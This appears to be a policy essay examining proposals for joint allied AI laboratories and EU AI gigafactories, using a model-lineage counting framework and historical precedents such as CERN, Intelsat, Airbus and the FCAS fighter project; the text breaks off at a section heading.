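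The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than the number of members, and could link data centres in different countries for some of the training. Appointed leaders would run it under government oversight. Governments could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and receive licences in return. The Blueprint leaves voting rules and the legal form to the founders. That is understandable in a short memo, but the founders would be most likely to quarrel over these subjects.

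The partnership's technical aim is a general model that is good at reasoning and planning, handles images as well as text, and is reliable enough for governments and sensitive industries. The partnership would fund many small experiments and a few very large training runs. It would also look for better algorithms, because it could not expect to match American spending. Members might share the first and most expensive stage of training and then adapt the resulting model to different uses, so their national models would all derive from the same base.

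Companies in member countries could then move "downstream" and concentrate on adapting the shared model and building applications. The Blueprint compares this to relying on public roads instead of building private ones. A company like Mistral could still train its own models, but a cheap shared model would give it less reason to. This weaker incentive would raise *a* only if Mistral would otherwise have caught up by itself, so the Blueprint implies that *a* is 0 and *j* is 1.

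If the partnership hired most of the leading machine-learning researchers, an existing developer might drop out. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in the field as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China, and hope to "call home" a large share of them. That would be harder than the figure suggests, because the count includes anyone born in France or Canada who has built a career in California, and citations are a poor measure of skill at running large training jobs.

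### Buying shares instead

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (July 2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes another way for countries to gain a stake in AGI. Governments, pension funds and private citizens around the world could buy shares in the companies already developing it. He calls this "basically the status quo", since investors can already do this with some of the companies. Governments would add rules for safe development and promise not to seize the companies.

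Ordinary shares might carry one vote each, and other classes 10 or 1,000. The company could reserve the stronger classes for founders or for citizens of countries that had accepted an agreement on responsible AI. Each foreign country might be limited to, say, 20 per cent. To make seizure harder, the company could place data centres in several countries or let a group of governments shut them down together.

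The main attraction of Bostrom's model is that it uses existing companies and property law. The companies also have more to gain from it than from a "CERN for AGI". *Open Global Investment*, a commentary on the proposal, rates their likely openness to the CERN as low and to the multi-company version of his model as medium to high, though some of the ratings in its table are guesses.

Bostrom also argues that shareholding would spread the gains more fairly than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He puts it at perhaps 0.90–0.92 for the world's shares, and at 0.96 for a project owned equally by Americans alone. By the same formula, a laboratory owned equally by the EU's 450 million people would score about 0.94, which is also less equal than open shareholding. But using this measure means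 treating a rich foreigner's shares as a substitute for a poor country's influence, which governments that want a joint laboratory are unlikely to accept.

The greater weakness for allied states is their lack of control. If they spent €31.5 billion on shares in a company worth €1 trillion, they would own about 3 per cent of it and receive the same share of any dividends. With ordinary shares, they could be outvoted on everything. They would not have the model's weights. Bostrom accepts that Washington might restrict foreign sales of the strongest AI and that rivals might keep their own projects for this reason. He argues that rivals would have even more reason to do so if the American government or a privately held company built AGI. That comparison is less relevant to a joint laboratory, whose members could keep using their own model if America cut them off.

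Buying shares does not change the number of lineages as long as several companies remain. Bostrom also describes a version in which governments favour a single company, which could buy its competitors. If it bought them all, only one lineage would remain, and the new shareholders would have jointly financed an exclusive project.

None of these authors makes a forecast in terms of a and j, so the values below are the ones their plans imply.

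| Design | National projects | Existing companies | a | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Continue | May fund programmes and license models | 0 | 0 at first, perhaps 1 later |
| Hoos and Irgens | Continue | Stay outside, but can share staff and results | 0 | Left open |
| Blueprint | Permitted, but seen as too weak | Members' companies move to applications | 0 | 1 |
| Shares in several companies | Continue | Sell shares | 0 | 0 |
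| Shares in one favoured company | Face pressure to stop | Merge or sell out | Up to N − 1 | 0 |

### Can only a pooled effort afford the frontier?

Training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or ten do, and Abecassis and colleagues base much of their case for a joint laboratory on this. They project that the price of the leading computing cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading training run from about $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion, though they warn that these figures are unreliable. A frontier programme also needs many experiments and a new model every few months, and they doubt that any bridge power could sustain this alone without something like a war economy.

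The think tank's plan would cost €31.5 billion over three years, or €10.5 billion a year. That is roughly a quarter of one per cent of Germany's economic output, so Germany could pay for it alone. The argument for pooling must therefore be that no single government would choose to spend so much on something so uncertain, or that the real cost will be much higher.

If the cost is much higher, pooling may not be enough either. Let b be the most that one member would pay each year, n the number of equal members and C the annual cost of staying at the frontier. A joint project makes the difference only while

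b < C < nb

Pooling makes the difference only while a project costs more than one country can afford but no more than the whole group can. If n equal members make fixed contributions and costs multiply by g each year, costs pass through this range in ln n / ln g years. The Blueprint's cluster prices grow by a factor of 1.9 a year, so seven members would have ln 7 / ln 1.9, or about three years. Doubling the membership to 14 would add only about one more year. Pooling thus helps a group enter the race, but to stay in it the members would have to keep raising their contributions or find a cheaper method.

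Abecassis and colleagues put a good deal of hope in the cheaper method, citing Mistral and China's DeepSeek, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. But both are single companies. If clever algorithms can replace most of the spending, a well-run national company may be able to reach the frontier too, and neighbouring countries have less need for a treaty. The case for a joint laboratory is strongest if good ideas reduce the cost a great deal but still leave it too high for any one member to pay. That could well happen, but the Blueprint makes a broader claim.

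A joint laboratory could be worth having even if it never reached the frontier. It might train engineers, assemble good data or solve a safety problem that companies neglect. Abecassis and colleagues list similar benefits but concede that only models close to the frontier would end the dependence that worries the members.

### Would a committee of states be too slow?

Bostrom thinks a new international organisation might take too long to establish and then struggle to match the speed of a company. He notes that no international body runs a frontier AI project, and no national government is publicly known to run one. The Centre for Future Generations answers that EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. That is quick for a public body, but EuroHPC later missed its hiring target. After recruiting 21 more people it had a staff of 36, while the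 proposed laboratory would need 3,000.

Daily decisions are probably the smaller problem. At the European Space Agency, which the Centre for Future Generations takes as a model, member states set the strategy and a director general runs the organisation. An AI laboratory could work the same way, so its programme directors would not need to ask 20 ministries before starting an experiment.

States move more slowly when they have to agree on a site, a founding budget or a later increase. Almost two and a half years passed between von der Leyen's promise and the launch of EFAI in December 2026. At the growth rate in the Blueprint, the price of a leading cluster rises more than fourfold in that time, so a budget that was adequate when ministers first discussed it can be far too small when they sign.

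Long-term funding, which Hoos and Irgens regard as one of CERN's great strengths, does not solve the problem of rising costs. CERN's members commit for at least seven years. If costs kept growing by a factor of 1.9 a year, a contribution that just covered the cost in the first year would cover only about a fiftieth of it in the seventh. The treaty could schedule increases in advance, but finance ministers would have to accept them before seeing any results. Income from licences would let the laboratory grow without a new agreement each time, but it would also give the laboratory a reason to put products ahead of research, which is partly why Hoos and Irgens want public money only.

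## What earlier joint projects did to national efforts

Allied governments have pooled expensive technology many times, and the AI proposals take their names from earlier projects: MacAskill's from Intelsat, the European laboratory plans from CERN, and the merged company proposal from Airbus. These three projects, the wartime atomic bomb and Europe's attempts to build a common fighter aircraft show which national efforts stopped, which continued and how long the arrangements lasted.

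The counting rule applies to earlier joint projects if N is the number of independent programmes that could build the best bomb, accelerator, satellite system or aircraft of the day. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the joint project, so each value of N is partly a judgement.

### Britain and the atomic bomb

In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that an atomic bomb would need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, where others had assumed tons. Britain started a bomb programme the next year under the cover name Tube Alloys, and it was ahead of the American one. In October 1941 Franklin Roosevelt suggested that the two countries coordinate their work or run it jointly. Winston Churchill did not reply until December, and the programmes stayed separate.

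By 1943 Britain was the junior partner. The United States had entered the war and planned to spend $85 million on the bomb in 1942–43, while Britain could not spare the labour and materials for full-scale plants. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which Roosevelt and Churchill signed that August, justifies pooling the two countries' work on the grounds that it would be faster and would avoid the waste of duplicating large plants on both sides of the Atlantic. British scientists moved to American laboratories, including Los Alamos, and Britain built no bomb plants of its own during the war.

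In return Britain got a veto, since neither country could use the bomb against a third without the other's consent. But Britain gave up a good deal, because the American president would decide what commercial advantage it could draw from atomic energy after the war, according to the US State Department's record of the terms.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full atomic collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it. Roosevelt died seven months later. American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement, so Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a photocopy. This agreement and the 1943 Quebec Agreement were both secret, and Congress had approved neither. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which ended technical cooperation after three years.

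British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb independently. They resented the American withdrawal and feared that the United States would return to isolationism and that Britain would lose its standing as a great power. Britain tested a plutonium bomb off the Australian coast in October 1952.

The merger made no difference to the count in 1945. Only the United States had a bomb, and Britain could hardly have built one during the war, so N was 1 and both a and j were 0. British work probably brought the American bomb forward, but the rule counts programmes, not dates. By the end of 1952 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had bombs, as they probably would have without the merger, although the Quebec Agreement had suspended the British programme for a few years.

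The design of the British bomb still drew on the Manhattan Project. Britain built its own reactors and made its own plutonium, but William Penney, who led the design work, had been at Los Alamos, and the bomb used the same implosion principle as the one dropped on Nagasaki. Similarly, a state that left a joint AI laboratory and trained new weights using the laboratory's recipes would add to the number of developers, but its models would probably share any flaws in those recipes.

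Britain's own programme also helped it regain American cooperation. Britain tested a thermonuclear design in November 1957, and the following year the two countries signed a treaty that again let them exchange nuclear materials, technology and information.

### CERN

After the war, European physics kept losing talented people to the United States, where laboratories had far more money. In an informal essay on CERN's founding, Seifert gives much of the credit for a solution to the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, who spent years persuading governments to share an accelerator. Accelerators drive particles to high energies so physicists can study their collisions. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi brought a supporting resolution to UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural organisation. Twelve states finished ratifying the founding convention in 1954, about four and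 a half years after the first public proposal.

Seifert suspects that Washington helped because a laboratory without reactors would tie West Germany to its neighbours and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. This inference may be wrong, but it would explain why the United States supported a competitor to its own laboratories.

CERN's members pooled only the largest machines. CERN's Proton Synchrotron, which started up in 1959, reached 28 billion electronvolts and was for a few months the most powerful accelerator in the world. The members kept their national laboratories and even founded new ones. France had a 3-billion-electronvolt machine at Saclay, Britain opened a 7-billion-electronvolt machine in 1964, and West Germany founded the DESY laboratory in Hamburg in 1959, when CERN already existed. In 1960 only the Brookhaven laboratory near New York had another machine in the Proton Synchrotron's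 class. N was therefore 1, a was 0 and j was 1, and CERN raised the number of such machines from one to two.

CERN absorbed national programmes later, as the machines became more expensive. Britain shut its big accelerator in 1978, two years after CERN started one seven kilometres around. Germany's DESY laboratory closed its last large collider in 2007, a year before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider, and now mostly produces X-rays for other sciences. Over about half a century, Europe's highest-energy collider physics became concentrated at a single site, although no treaty forbids a second.

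The national laboratories could accept the change partly because CERN publishes its results and does not sell a product, so no member's companies lost a market to it. Most physicists who use CERN also work for universities or institutes at home. An AI laboratory that licensed its models, as the Centre for Future Generations wants, would compete with its members' own companies from the start.

### Intelsat

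AT&T, which ran most American telephone services, planned an international satellite system before governments took over satellite communications. It told the regulator about the plan in the summer of 1960. According to Forethought's report *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025), the US government objected because AT&T would have served the busy routes between rich countries, while the government wanted to reach developing countries before they drifted towards the Soviet Union. The armed forces also preferred a system with simpler ground stations.

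Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 and told it to build a global satellite communications system with other countries. Telephone companies held half the shares and the public held the other half. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated together for the best terms they could get. In August 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the satellites.

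Votes depended on each country's expected use of the system. New members could take up to 17 per cent of the votes, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, but the United States was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1 per cent, which looks like a slip for 61.0, since 60.1 could have shrunk to 49.9 per cent, below the guaranteed minimum, while 61.0 would have shrunk to no less than 50.6.

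The United States still needed allies for 14 types of important decision, which required a further 12.5 per cent of the votes. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the United States could override a European veto with their votes but could not act alone. Most decisions were unanimous. MacAskill's plan for AGI uses the same combination of an American majority and extra votes for important decisions.

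Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. AT&T never built its own system. If it would otherwise have done so and Europe would not, then Intelsat created an international monopoly in place of a private one, and the number of systems was the same as it would have been without Intelsat.

The monopoly didn't last. The interim agreements had ruled out regional systems but provided for a renegotiation, and by the time it took place the allies were in a stronger position. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent, provided for COMSAT to hand over management, and set out a procedure for starting separate systems. The Soviet Union had set up a small rival system in 1971. National systems followed during the 1970s, regional ones such as Europe's Eutelsat during the 1980s,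 and fibre-optic cables took over much of the telephone business in the 1990s. Competition pushed down Intelsat's prices, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to seek developing countries' support. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

MacAskill and Hadshar call Intelsat a proof of concept for a multinational project in a commercially and strategically important technology. They are right about the speed, since the founders needed only two years to get from the American law to the interim agreements. Intelsat is less encouraging for anyone who wants a project to stay exclusive, because its ban on rivals lasted nine years and ended once the partners no longer needed it. Nine years could be enough if the project built AGI during the interim period. But MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the United States might refuse to give up later influence in exchange for early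 control if it expected its lead to grow.

Forethought also concedes that AGI would matter far more to armed forces than communications satellites did. Militaries kept their own satellites, which left Intelsat free to serve civilians. Separating military from civilian use would be harder with AI, since a model that plans a company's deliveries can probably help plan an army's as well. Forethought suggests limiting full membership to a few close allies, perhaps the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence.

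### Airbus

European companies built good airliners in the 1960s but sold too few of them. Britain's Hawker Siddeley built 117 Tridents, while Boeing built more than 1,800 of its similar 727. The Trident, Britain's One-Eleven and France's Caravelle each had too small a market to pay for a family of successors.

France and West Germany founded Airbus Industrie in December 1970 to build one wide-body airliner, the A300. The British government had pulled out the year before, though Hawker Siddeley stayed on to supply the wings. Spain's CASA joined in 1971 and British Aerospace in 1979. The French and German partners then held 37.9 per cent each, the British 20 per cent and the Spanish 4.2 per cent.

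Airbus Industrie sold aircraft but owned hardly any factories. The partners kept their own plants and engineers, made different sections of each aircraft and sold them to the partnership. This gave them a reason to overcharge. A partner with a share s that raised its price by €1 gained €1 as a supplier and lost only €s as an owner, so it came out ahead by

1 − s

The French partner would keep 62 cents of every extra euro and the Spanish partner 96 cents. If a single company owns everything, s is 1 and the gain disappears.

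The French, German and Spanish partners merged in 2000 to form EADS. The following year EADS and BAE Systems, British Aerospace's successor, put their Airbus factories into one company, and BAE sold its 20 per cent in 2006. By then no European country had a large airliner of its own left to go back to. The companies had put their money and engineers into Airbus and let the older aircraft go out of production. (Makers of smaller aircraft held out longer. The Dutch company Fokker came under the control of Airbus's German partner in 1993, and went bankrupt in 1996 after the German parent company withdrew its support.)

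Airbus clearly reduced the number of European manufacturers, but its effect at the frontier depends on what would have happened to the American ones without it. Lockheed left the airliner business in the 1980s, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. If Boeing would have been the only one left anyway, Airbus raised the count from one to two. If McDonnell Douglas failed because of Airbus, the count stayed at two (N = 2, a = 1, j = 1). Me-too strategists in AI seem to find the first possibility more likely than they should, because it requires Europe's national manufacturers to have had no future.

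That assumption is reasonable for airliners, given how few Tridents Hawker Siddeley sold. Anyone who wants to merge European AI companies would have to show that it also holds for AI.

Airbus also took 33 years to overtake Boeing in annual airliner deliveries, which it first did in 2003. It could take that long because airliners stay in production for decades, airlines wanted a second supplier, and governments lent it development money that it repaid out of sales. Old national habits persisted even after the merger. In 2006 it emerged that engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse had used different versions of the same design software for the A380, so the wiring did not fit. The resulting delays cost the company nearly €5 billion in expected profit.

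### Eurofighter, Rafale and FCAS

In the early 1980s Britain, West Germany, Italy, Spain and France discussed building a new fighter together. France wanted to lead the design and needed an aircraft light enough for its carriers. The French manufacturer Dassault left in 1985, as O'Sullivan recalls in *New French fighters, Germany out of the picture* (2026), and went on to build the Rafale. The other four states continued with what became the Eurofighter.

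Britain and France both flew their own demonstrators in 1986, so each could probably have built a fighter alone. That makes N, the number of states able to do so, equal to 2. If all five states had shared a single aircraft, both national efforts would have ended and one project would have remained (2 − 2 + 1 = 1). Because France stayed out, only the separate British effort stopped, which left two projects (2 − 1 + 1 = 2).

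Building the Rafale alone did not save France much time. The Rafale reached the French navy in 2001, and the Eurofighter entered service in 2003. But France got an aircraft that could fly from a carrier and deliver French nuclear weapons, and Dassault kept its skill at designing complete fighters.

That skill mattered when France and Germany tried again in 2017 with the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a fighter that would work with drones and a shared data network. Spain joined later. Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain, shook hands with Dassault at the Berlin air show eight years before the project ended, according to Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce*. The two companies never agreed on who would lead. Tech Times' *Germany Kills €100 Billion FCAS Fighter at ILA Berlin* (2026) reports that the project took nine years and €4 billion and produced no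 prototype.

France and Germany abandoned the joint fighter jet project on 8 June 2026. Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron had concluded that the companies would not agree, according to a German official cited in Space War's *Spain says end of joint fighter jet project 'worrying for Europe'*. Both leaders wanted the project but could not make it work without the companies' consent. Spain's defence minister, Margarita Robles, complained that industry's interests had come before Europe's security.

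France now plans a national fighter that would fly conventional missions in 2040, according to Ruitenberg (2026), in *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse*. The defence ministry will start the prototype phase in 2027 and full development in 2029, according to Lausson's *Successeur du Rafale* (2026). France still wants to work with Germany on the data network, so that their aircraft can fight together. Defence Minister Catherine Vautrin said almost all of the 2.5 billion already invested would help France to continue, according to Space War's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040*.

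Germany has fewer options. Airbus and seven other companies, most of them German, formed an alliance within days to build a fighter (Space War, *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*). But Defence Minister Boris Pistorius does not believe German industry can manage such a project alone (Linnemann, *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*, 2026). He intends to choose between two partnerships by the end of March 2027. One is GCAP, the fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan want in service in 2035. The other is a new European project with Spain and possibly Sweden, which would not deliver until the early 2040s. A ministry paper reportedly recommends partnering with Sweden and Spain (Linnemann, *Schweden oder Briten*, 2026).

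If FCAS had succeeded, it and GCAP would have given these countries two new fighters. They may still end up with two, the French aircraft and GCAP's, if Germany joins GCAP. If Germany instead starts a new European project that succeeds, there will be three.

### What work-share rules cost

Italy and Japan, two of the existing GCAP partners, reportedly fear that admitting Germany as a full partner would slow the project and take work from their own industries, though the Italian government says it supports German participation. Their worry comes from *juste retour* ("fair return"), a custom in European arms projects by which each state expects its companies to receive contracts roughly in proportion to what it pays.

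The four Eurofighter states based their shares of production on how many aircraft they planned to buy.

| State | Planned aircraft | Share of 620 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 232 | 37.4% |
| Germany | 180 | 29.0% |
| Italy | 121 | 19.5% |
| Spain | 87 | 14.0% |

Germany had planned to buy 250 aircraft, and when it cut its order, the partners had to renegotiate who would make what. All four countries also wanted to assemble the fighter at home, so they set up four assembly lines.

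Splitting production between assembly lines loses some of the benefit of practice. By a traditional estimate, the labour needed per aircraft falls by about 20 per cent each time total output doubles. If four equal lines build 155 aircraft each instead of one line building 620, each line misses two doublings, and its last aircraft takes 1/0.8², or about 1.56, times as much labour to assemble as the last from a single line. Final assembly is only a small part of a fighter's cost, but the same loss can occur wherever partners duplicate work.

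Defence economists use a rule of thumb that, with n partners, total development cost is about √n times that of a national project, and development takes about the cube root of n times as long. Four partners would therefore spend twice as much between them and take 1.6 times as long. Each would pay half of what it would have paid alone, which is why finance ministers continue to agree to such projects.

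For three partners, the rule predicts a total 1.7 times the national cost. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, says French companies could build a fighter for "well below" €50 billion. Press reports valued FCAS at €100 billion, an equal third of which would have been €33 billion. The comparison is loose because FCAS also included drones and the data network, and Trappier has an obvious interest in a low estimate. If the French fighter costs €50 billion, France will have paid extra for control, but if Trappier is right, the difference could be small.

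The rule would be bad news for a joint AI project that divided its work like a fighter programme. Without such a rule, pooling makes the difference while C, the annual cost of the frontier, lies between b, the most one member would pay, and nb. If work-sharing raises the total to C√n, that total must stay below nb, so the range shrinks to

b < C < b√n

At the cost growth the 2025 Blueprint projects, pooling would help seven members for about a year and a half instead of three years, because the square root halves that period.

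The delay makes things worse. By the rule of thumb, if one country could build a frontier laboratory in two years, seven would take 3.8. The cost of the target would rise 3.2-fold in the extra 1.8 years, but seven members could afford a target at most √7, or 2.6, times as expensive as one member could, so the group would do worse than a single determined member. Nobody has tested the rule on AI, and it may well exaggerate the problem, but it shows how easily national quotas could use up the savings from pooling.

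States can avoid most of this. Intelsat gave members contracts in proportion to their investment only if their companies were competitive on price and quality. CERN builds its accelerators at one site under one management. An AI laboratory with a central staff could do the same, although ministers would then have to explain why they were funding chips and salaries in another country.

### When absorption lasted

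| Case | Was one partner far ahead? | Could a partner go it alone? | Did ownership move? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Yes, the United States | Yes, Britain after the war | No | Britain stopped, then restarted |
| CERN | No | Less and less, for the largest machines | Yes, for the shared machines | National colliders closed over about 50 years |
| Intelsat | Yes, the United States | At first only the United States | Yes, for the satellites | Separate systems appeared after about a decade |
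| Airbus | No | Not for long | Yes, fully by 2001 | National airliners disappeared |
| Eurofighter | No | Yes, France | No | France left and four states stayed |
| FCAS | No | Yes, France, according to Dassault | No | The joint fighter collapsed |

Cost seems to have been the most lasting reason for members to stay in joint projects. At CERN and Airbus, each generation of machines or aircraft was more expensive than the last, so a member that left would have found it increasingly hard to compete. A fighter costs less than France is willing to pay alone but more than Germany thinks it can manage alone, so it is unsurprising that France has left joint fighter projects twice while Germany is looking for new partners.

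When one partner has a large technical lead, the others can quickly fold their national efforts into the joint project, because they have little to lose by stopping their own work. But they then depend on the leader's goodwill, and the United States cut off Britain as soon as Congress saw no reason to share. The arrangement can also weaken as partners catch up, as when Intelsat's other members loosened the monopoly once they were strong enough. An exclusive AI project led by the United States would have both weaknesses, because Washington could shut out its allies, and allies that caught up could start their own projects.

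The transfer of ownership made Airbus hard to undo. Dassault could leave FCAS with its design office intact, whereas no Airbus partner could have revived a national airliner after 2001 without breaking up a working company. But when the partners merged, they had already worked together for 30 years and had a successful product to protect, so the merger may have been as much a result of lasting cooperation as a cause of it. Governments that started by merging their AI companies would skip the stage in which the Airbus partners learned to trust one another.

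Besides money, France's two exits had three things in common: France had its own military requirements, its leading company wanted control, and the company had kept every skill needed to design a fighter. Trappier still says that Dassault is open to cooperation but does not develop aircraft jointly with foreign countries, according to Boursorama's *Super Rafale* (2026). An AI company that joined a consortium but kept its researchers, training data and chips would be just as free to leave.

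### How far these cases apply to AI

Six projects are too few to separate the effects of different conditions, and all six are famous. Europe's first joint space rocket is less well known. Britain built the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, but the partners cancelled it in the early 1970s without ever putting a satellite into orbit. A list that included forgotten joint projects would probably contain more failures, so the success of CERN and Airbus is weak evidence about a new project's odds.

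Fighters also take much longer to develop than AI models. A fighter takes 15 years or more, so governments have time to quarrel, leave and start again without losing their chance. AI developers release new models within months. A joint AI project that lasted only three years, as the Quebec arrangement did, might cover the whole period in which it mattered. If it spent nine years arguing about leadership, like FCAS, it would almost certainly miss that period.

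None of the earlier projects had to win over several private companies that were already far ahead and growing fast. AT&T was the closest to such a company, but it depended on government rockets, and Congress gave the job to COMSAT before AT&T had a working satellite network. Forethought notes that private companies own almost all of today's AI chips, and that the United States depends more on its allies for AI, above all for chips, than it did for satellites. The allies could therefore bargain harder than they did in 1964, though the negotiations might take longer.

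Model weights are also far easier to copy than anything in these cases. A state that left CERN could not take part of the accelerator with it, and Britain needed almost six years to turn what it had learned in America into a bomb. A state with a copy of a joint project's weights could run the model on the day it left. It would become another competitor immediately, though a separate model lineage would begin only when it trained a new model from scratch.

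## European AI gigafactories and shared computing

An AI gigafactory is a very large computing centre that a group of companies and public bodies builds and runs, with the EU and its member states as guaranteed customers. The EU hopes to support up to seven. Like any shared computing centre, a gigafactory affects the number of lineages only through what its customers do with their computing time, which could range from training a frontier model to running a chatbot for a town council.

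### From InvestAI to the 2026 call

Von der Leyen announced InvestAI at the Paris summit in February 2025. The plan was to raise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for four gigafactories. The Commission then invited expressions of interest in building them and had received 76 by June, for sites in 16 member states. These were non-binding, but the response was strong enough for the EU to raise the number of sites to seven, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

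EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme, was the obvious body to run the scheme, but it lacked the legal power. The Commission described the existing rules as "not fully equipped" for gigafactories in a proposal that the Council of the EU published, and the Council changed them in January 2026. The new rules let governments either pay for part of a site's equipment or promise to buy computing time from it. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026) explains that EuroHPC's call for bids, opened on 30 July, uses only the second method.

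The EU also has 19 AI Factories, which are much smaller than gigafactories. They are public centres attached to supercomputers and give start-ups and small companies free support. *AI Gigafactories Info session* (EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, 2026) puts their cost at €2.6 billion across 16 countries. The most powerful of these supercomputers, JUPITER in Germany, came fifth in the November 2026 world ranking, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, 2026). That ranking measures performance on scientific calculations, and many companies never enter their AI clusters, so it is a poor guide to Europe's position in AI. A gigafactory would need three to four times JUPITER's AI computing power, and private investors would pay for most of the gigafactory.

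### How big the sites would be

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) measures a site's computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. A chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system counts as 7.26 H100s, so a site with modern equipment needs far fewer chips than its H100-equivalent figure.

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum at opening, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
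| Minimum after expansion, in H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| The same expanded site in Vera Rubin chips | About 10,300 | About 13,800 |
| EU money at opening | €100m | €200m |
| Further EU money for expansion | Up to €400m | Up to €800m |

Of the seven planned European AI gigafactories, only the three large sites have to meet a 100,000-chip requirement, and they could meet it with about 14,000 cutting-edge chips. A medium site could open with about 3,400 such chips, slightly fewer than the 3,800 Mistral used to train Large 4, though Mistral's were probably older. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, overstates the requirement by giving every site at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips.

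The seven sites together would have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents after expansion. The Centre for Future Generations proposed a laboratory with 400,000 chips, or nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents at EuroHPC's rate of 3.44 per chip. The whole gigafactory programme could therefore meet its targets with less than half that laboratory's computing power. Bidders may build more, and bidders for large sites earn extra points for capacity up to 200,000 H100-equivalents.

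### Who pays, and when

The advertised total is about €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and €20 billion from private investors, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). The EU's share would be €5 billion, but it has committed only €1 billion, from a budget that ends in 2027. Member states must at least match whatever the EU pays.

Governments would buy computing time for five years and start paying when the site opens. The consortium therefore has to raise the construction money first, although it can show its lenders a guaranteed customer. EuroHPC JU estimates that each site will cost at least €4–5 billion.

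The EU's purchases also cannot exceed 17 per cent of what a consortium spends on computing equipment. To spend its full €5 billion, the EU would need the consortia to buy

€5 billion / 0.17 = €29.4 billion

of equipment. That is nearly the entire €30 billion, with almost nothing left for buildings and power connections. Either private investors will have to put in more than advertised or governments will end up spending less.

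### Bidders and deadlines

Companies, public bodies and investors can bid together. An EU-controlled company or public body must lead each consortium, and the sites must be in the EU, but partners can come from other countries, including the United States. Between them, the members need turnover averaging more than €200 million a year and recent experience building and running a data centre of at least 5 megawatts, a thirtieth of the 150 megawatts an expanded large site would draw.

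Eighteen member states have signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly. They include France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Poland, but not the Netherlands. Portugal is preparing a bid for Sines, a port with undersea cables, and would spend up to €200 million on computing time there, which EuroHPC would match, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). The head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said that German investors were interested but worried about bureaucracy. An application can run to 300 pages.

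In October the EU moved the original deadline of 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Bidders for large contracts usually submit at the last moment, so this was not a strong sign of trouble. On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says member states needed time to finish their budgets and commit their money. The deadline for large sites stayed at 3 December, and by 5 December EuroHPC had apparently not announced who had bid.

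EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027, though the February deadline leaves little time to choose the medium sites. Winners must open within 18 months of signing their contracts, so the first sites should start operating in the second half of 2028. Expansion would come later, up to a year after the next EU budget funds it.

### How much time the public would get

Governments do not receive a fixed percentage of a site. They receive as many hours as their money buys. If they spend M euros over five years at an average price of p euros per H100-equivalent hour, on a site with K H100-equivalents, their share of the site is

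M / (p × K × 43,800)

because five years contain about 43,800 hours. A large site would open with €400 million of public purchases and 40,000 H100-equivalents. At an invented price of €2 an hour, governments would get 200 million hours, or about 11 per cent of the site. The consortium would sell the other 89 per cent to whoever wanted it.

At large sites, only 60 per cent of the public hours are for developing models, including training and fine-tuning. The other 40 per cent are for ready-made AI services, mainly for public administrations and small companies. (At medium sites the split is even.) The public buyers would thus have about 120 million hours for development. Spread evenly over five years, that equals running 2,700 H100-equivalents, or fewer than 400 Vera Rubin chips, around the clock.

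The public buyers could also save up all 120 million hours for a single six-month run, which would occupy about 27,000 H100-equivalents, two-thirds of the site. If they ask for "a single, undivided allocation" for exceptionally heavy work such as training a large model, the consortium only has to make its best efforts to provide one, and by then it may have sold most of the chips to other customers. The buyers would also have to agree among themselves. In answers it published before the call, EuroHPC JU left each member state to allocate its own share, so a government would have to give up five years of computing time that its own universities and companies could have used, in order to help train one model, quite possibly in another country.

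### One customer or a hundred

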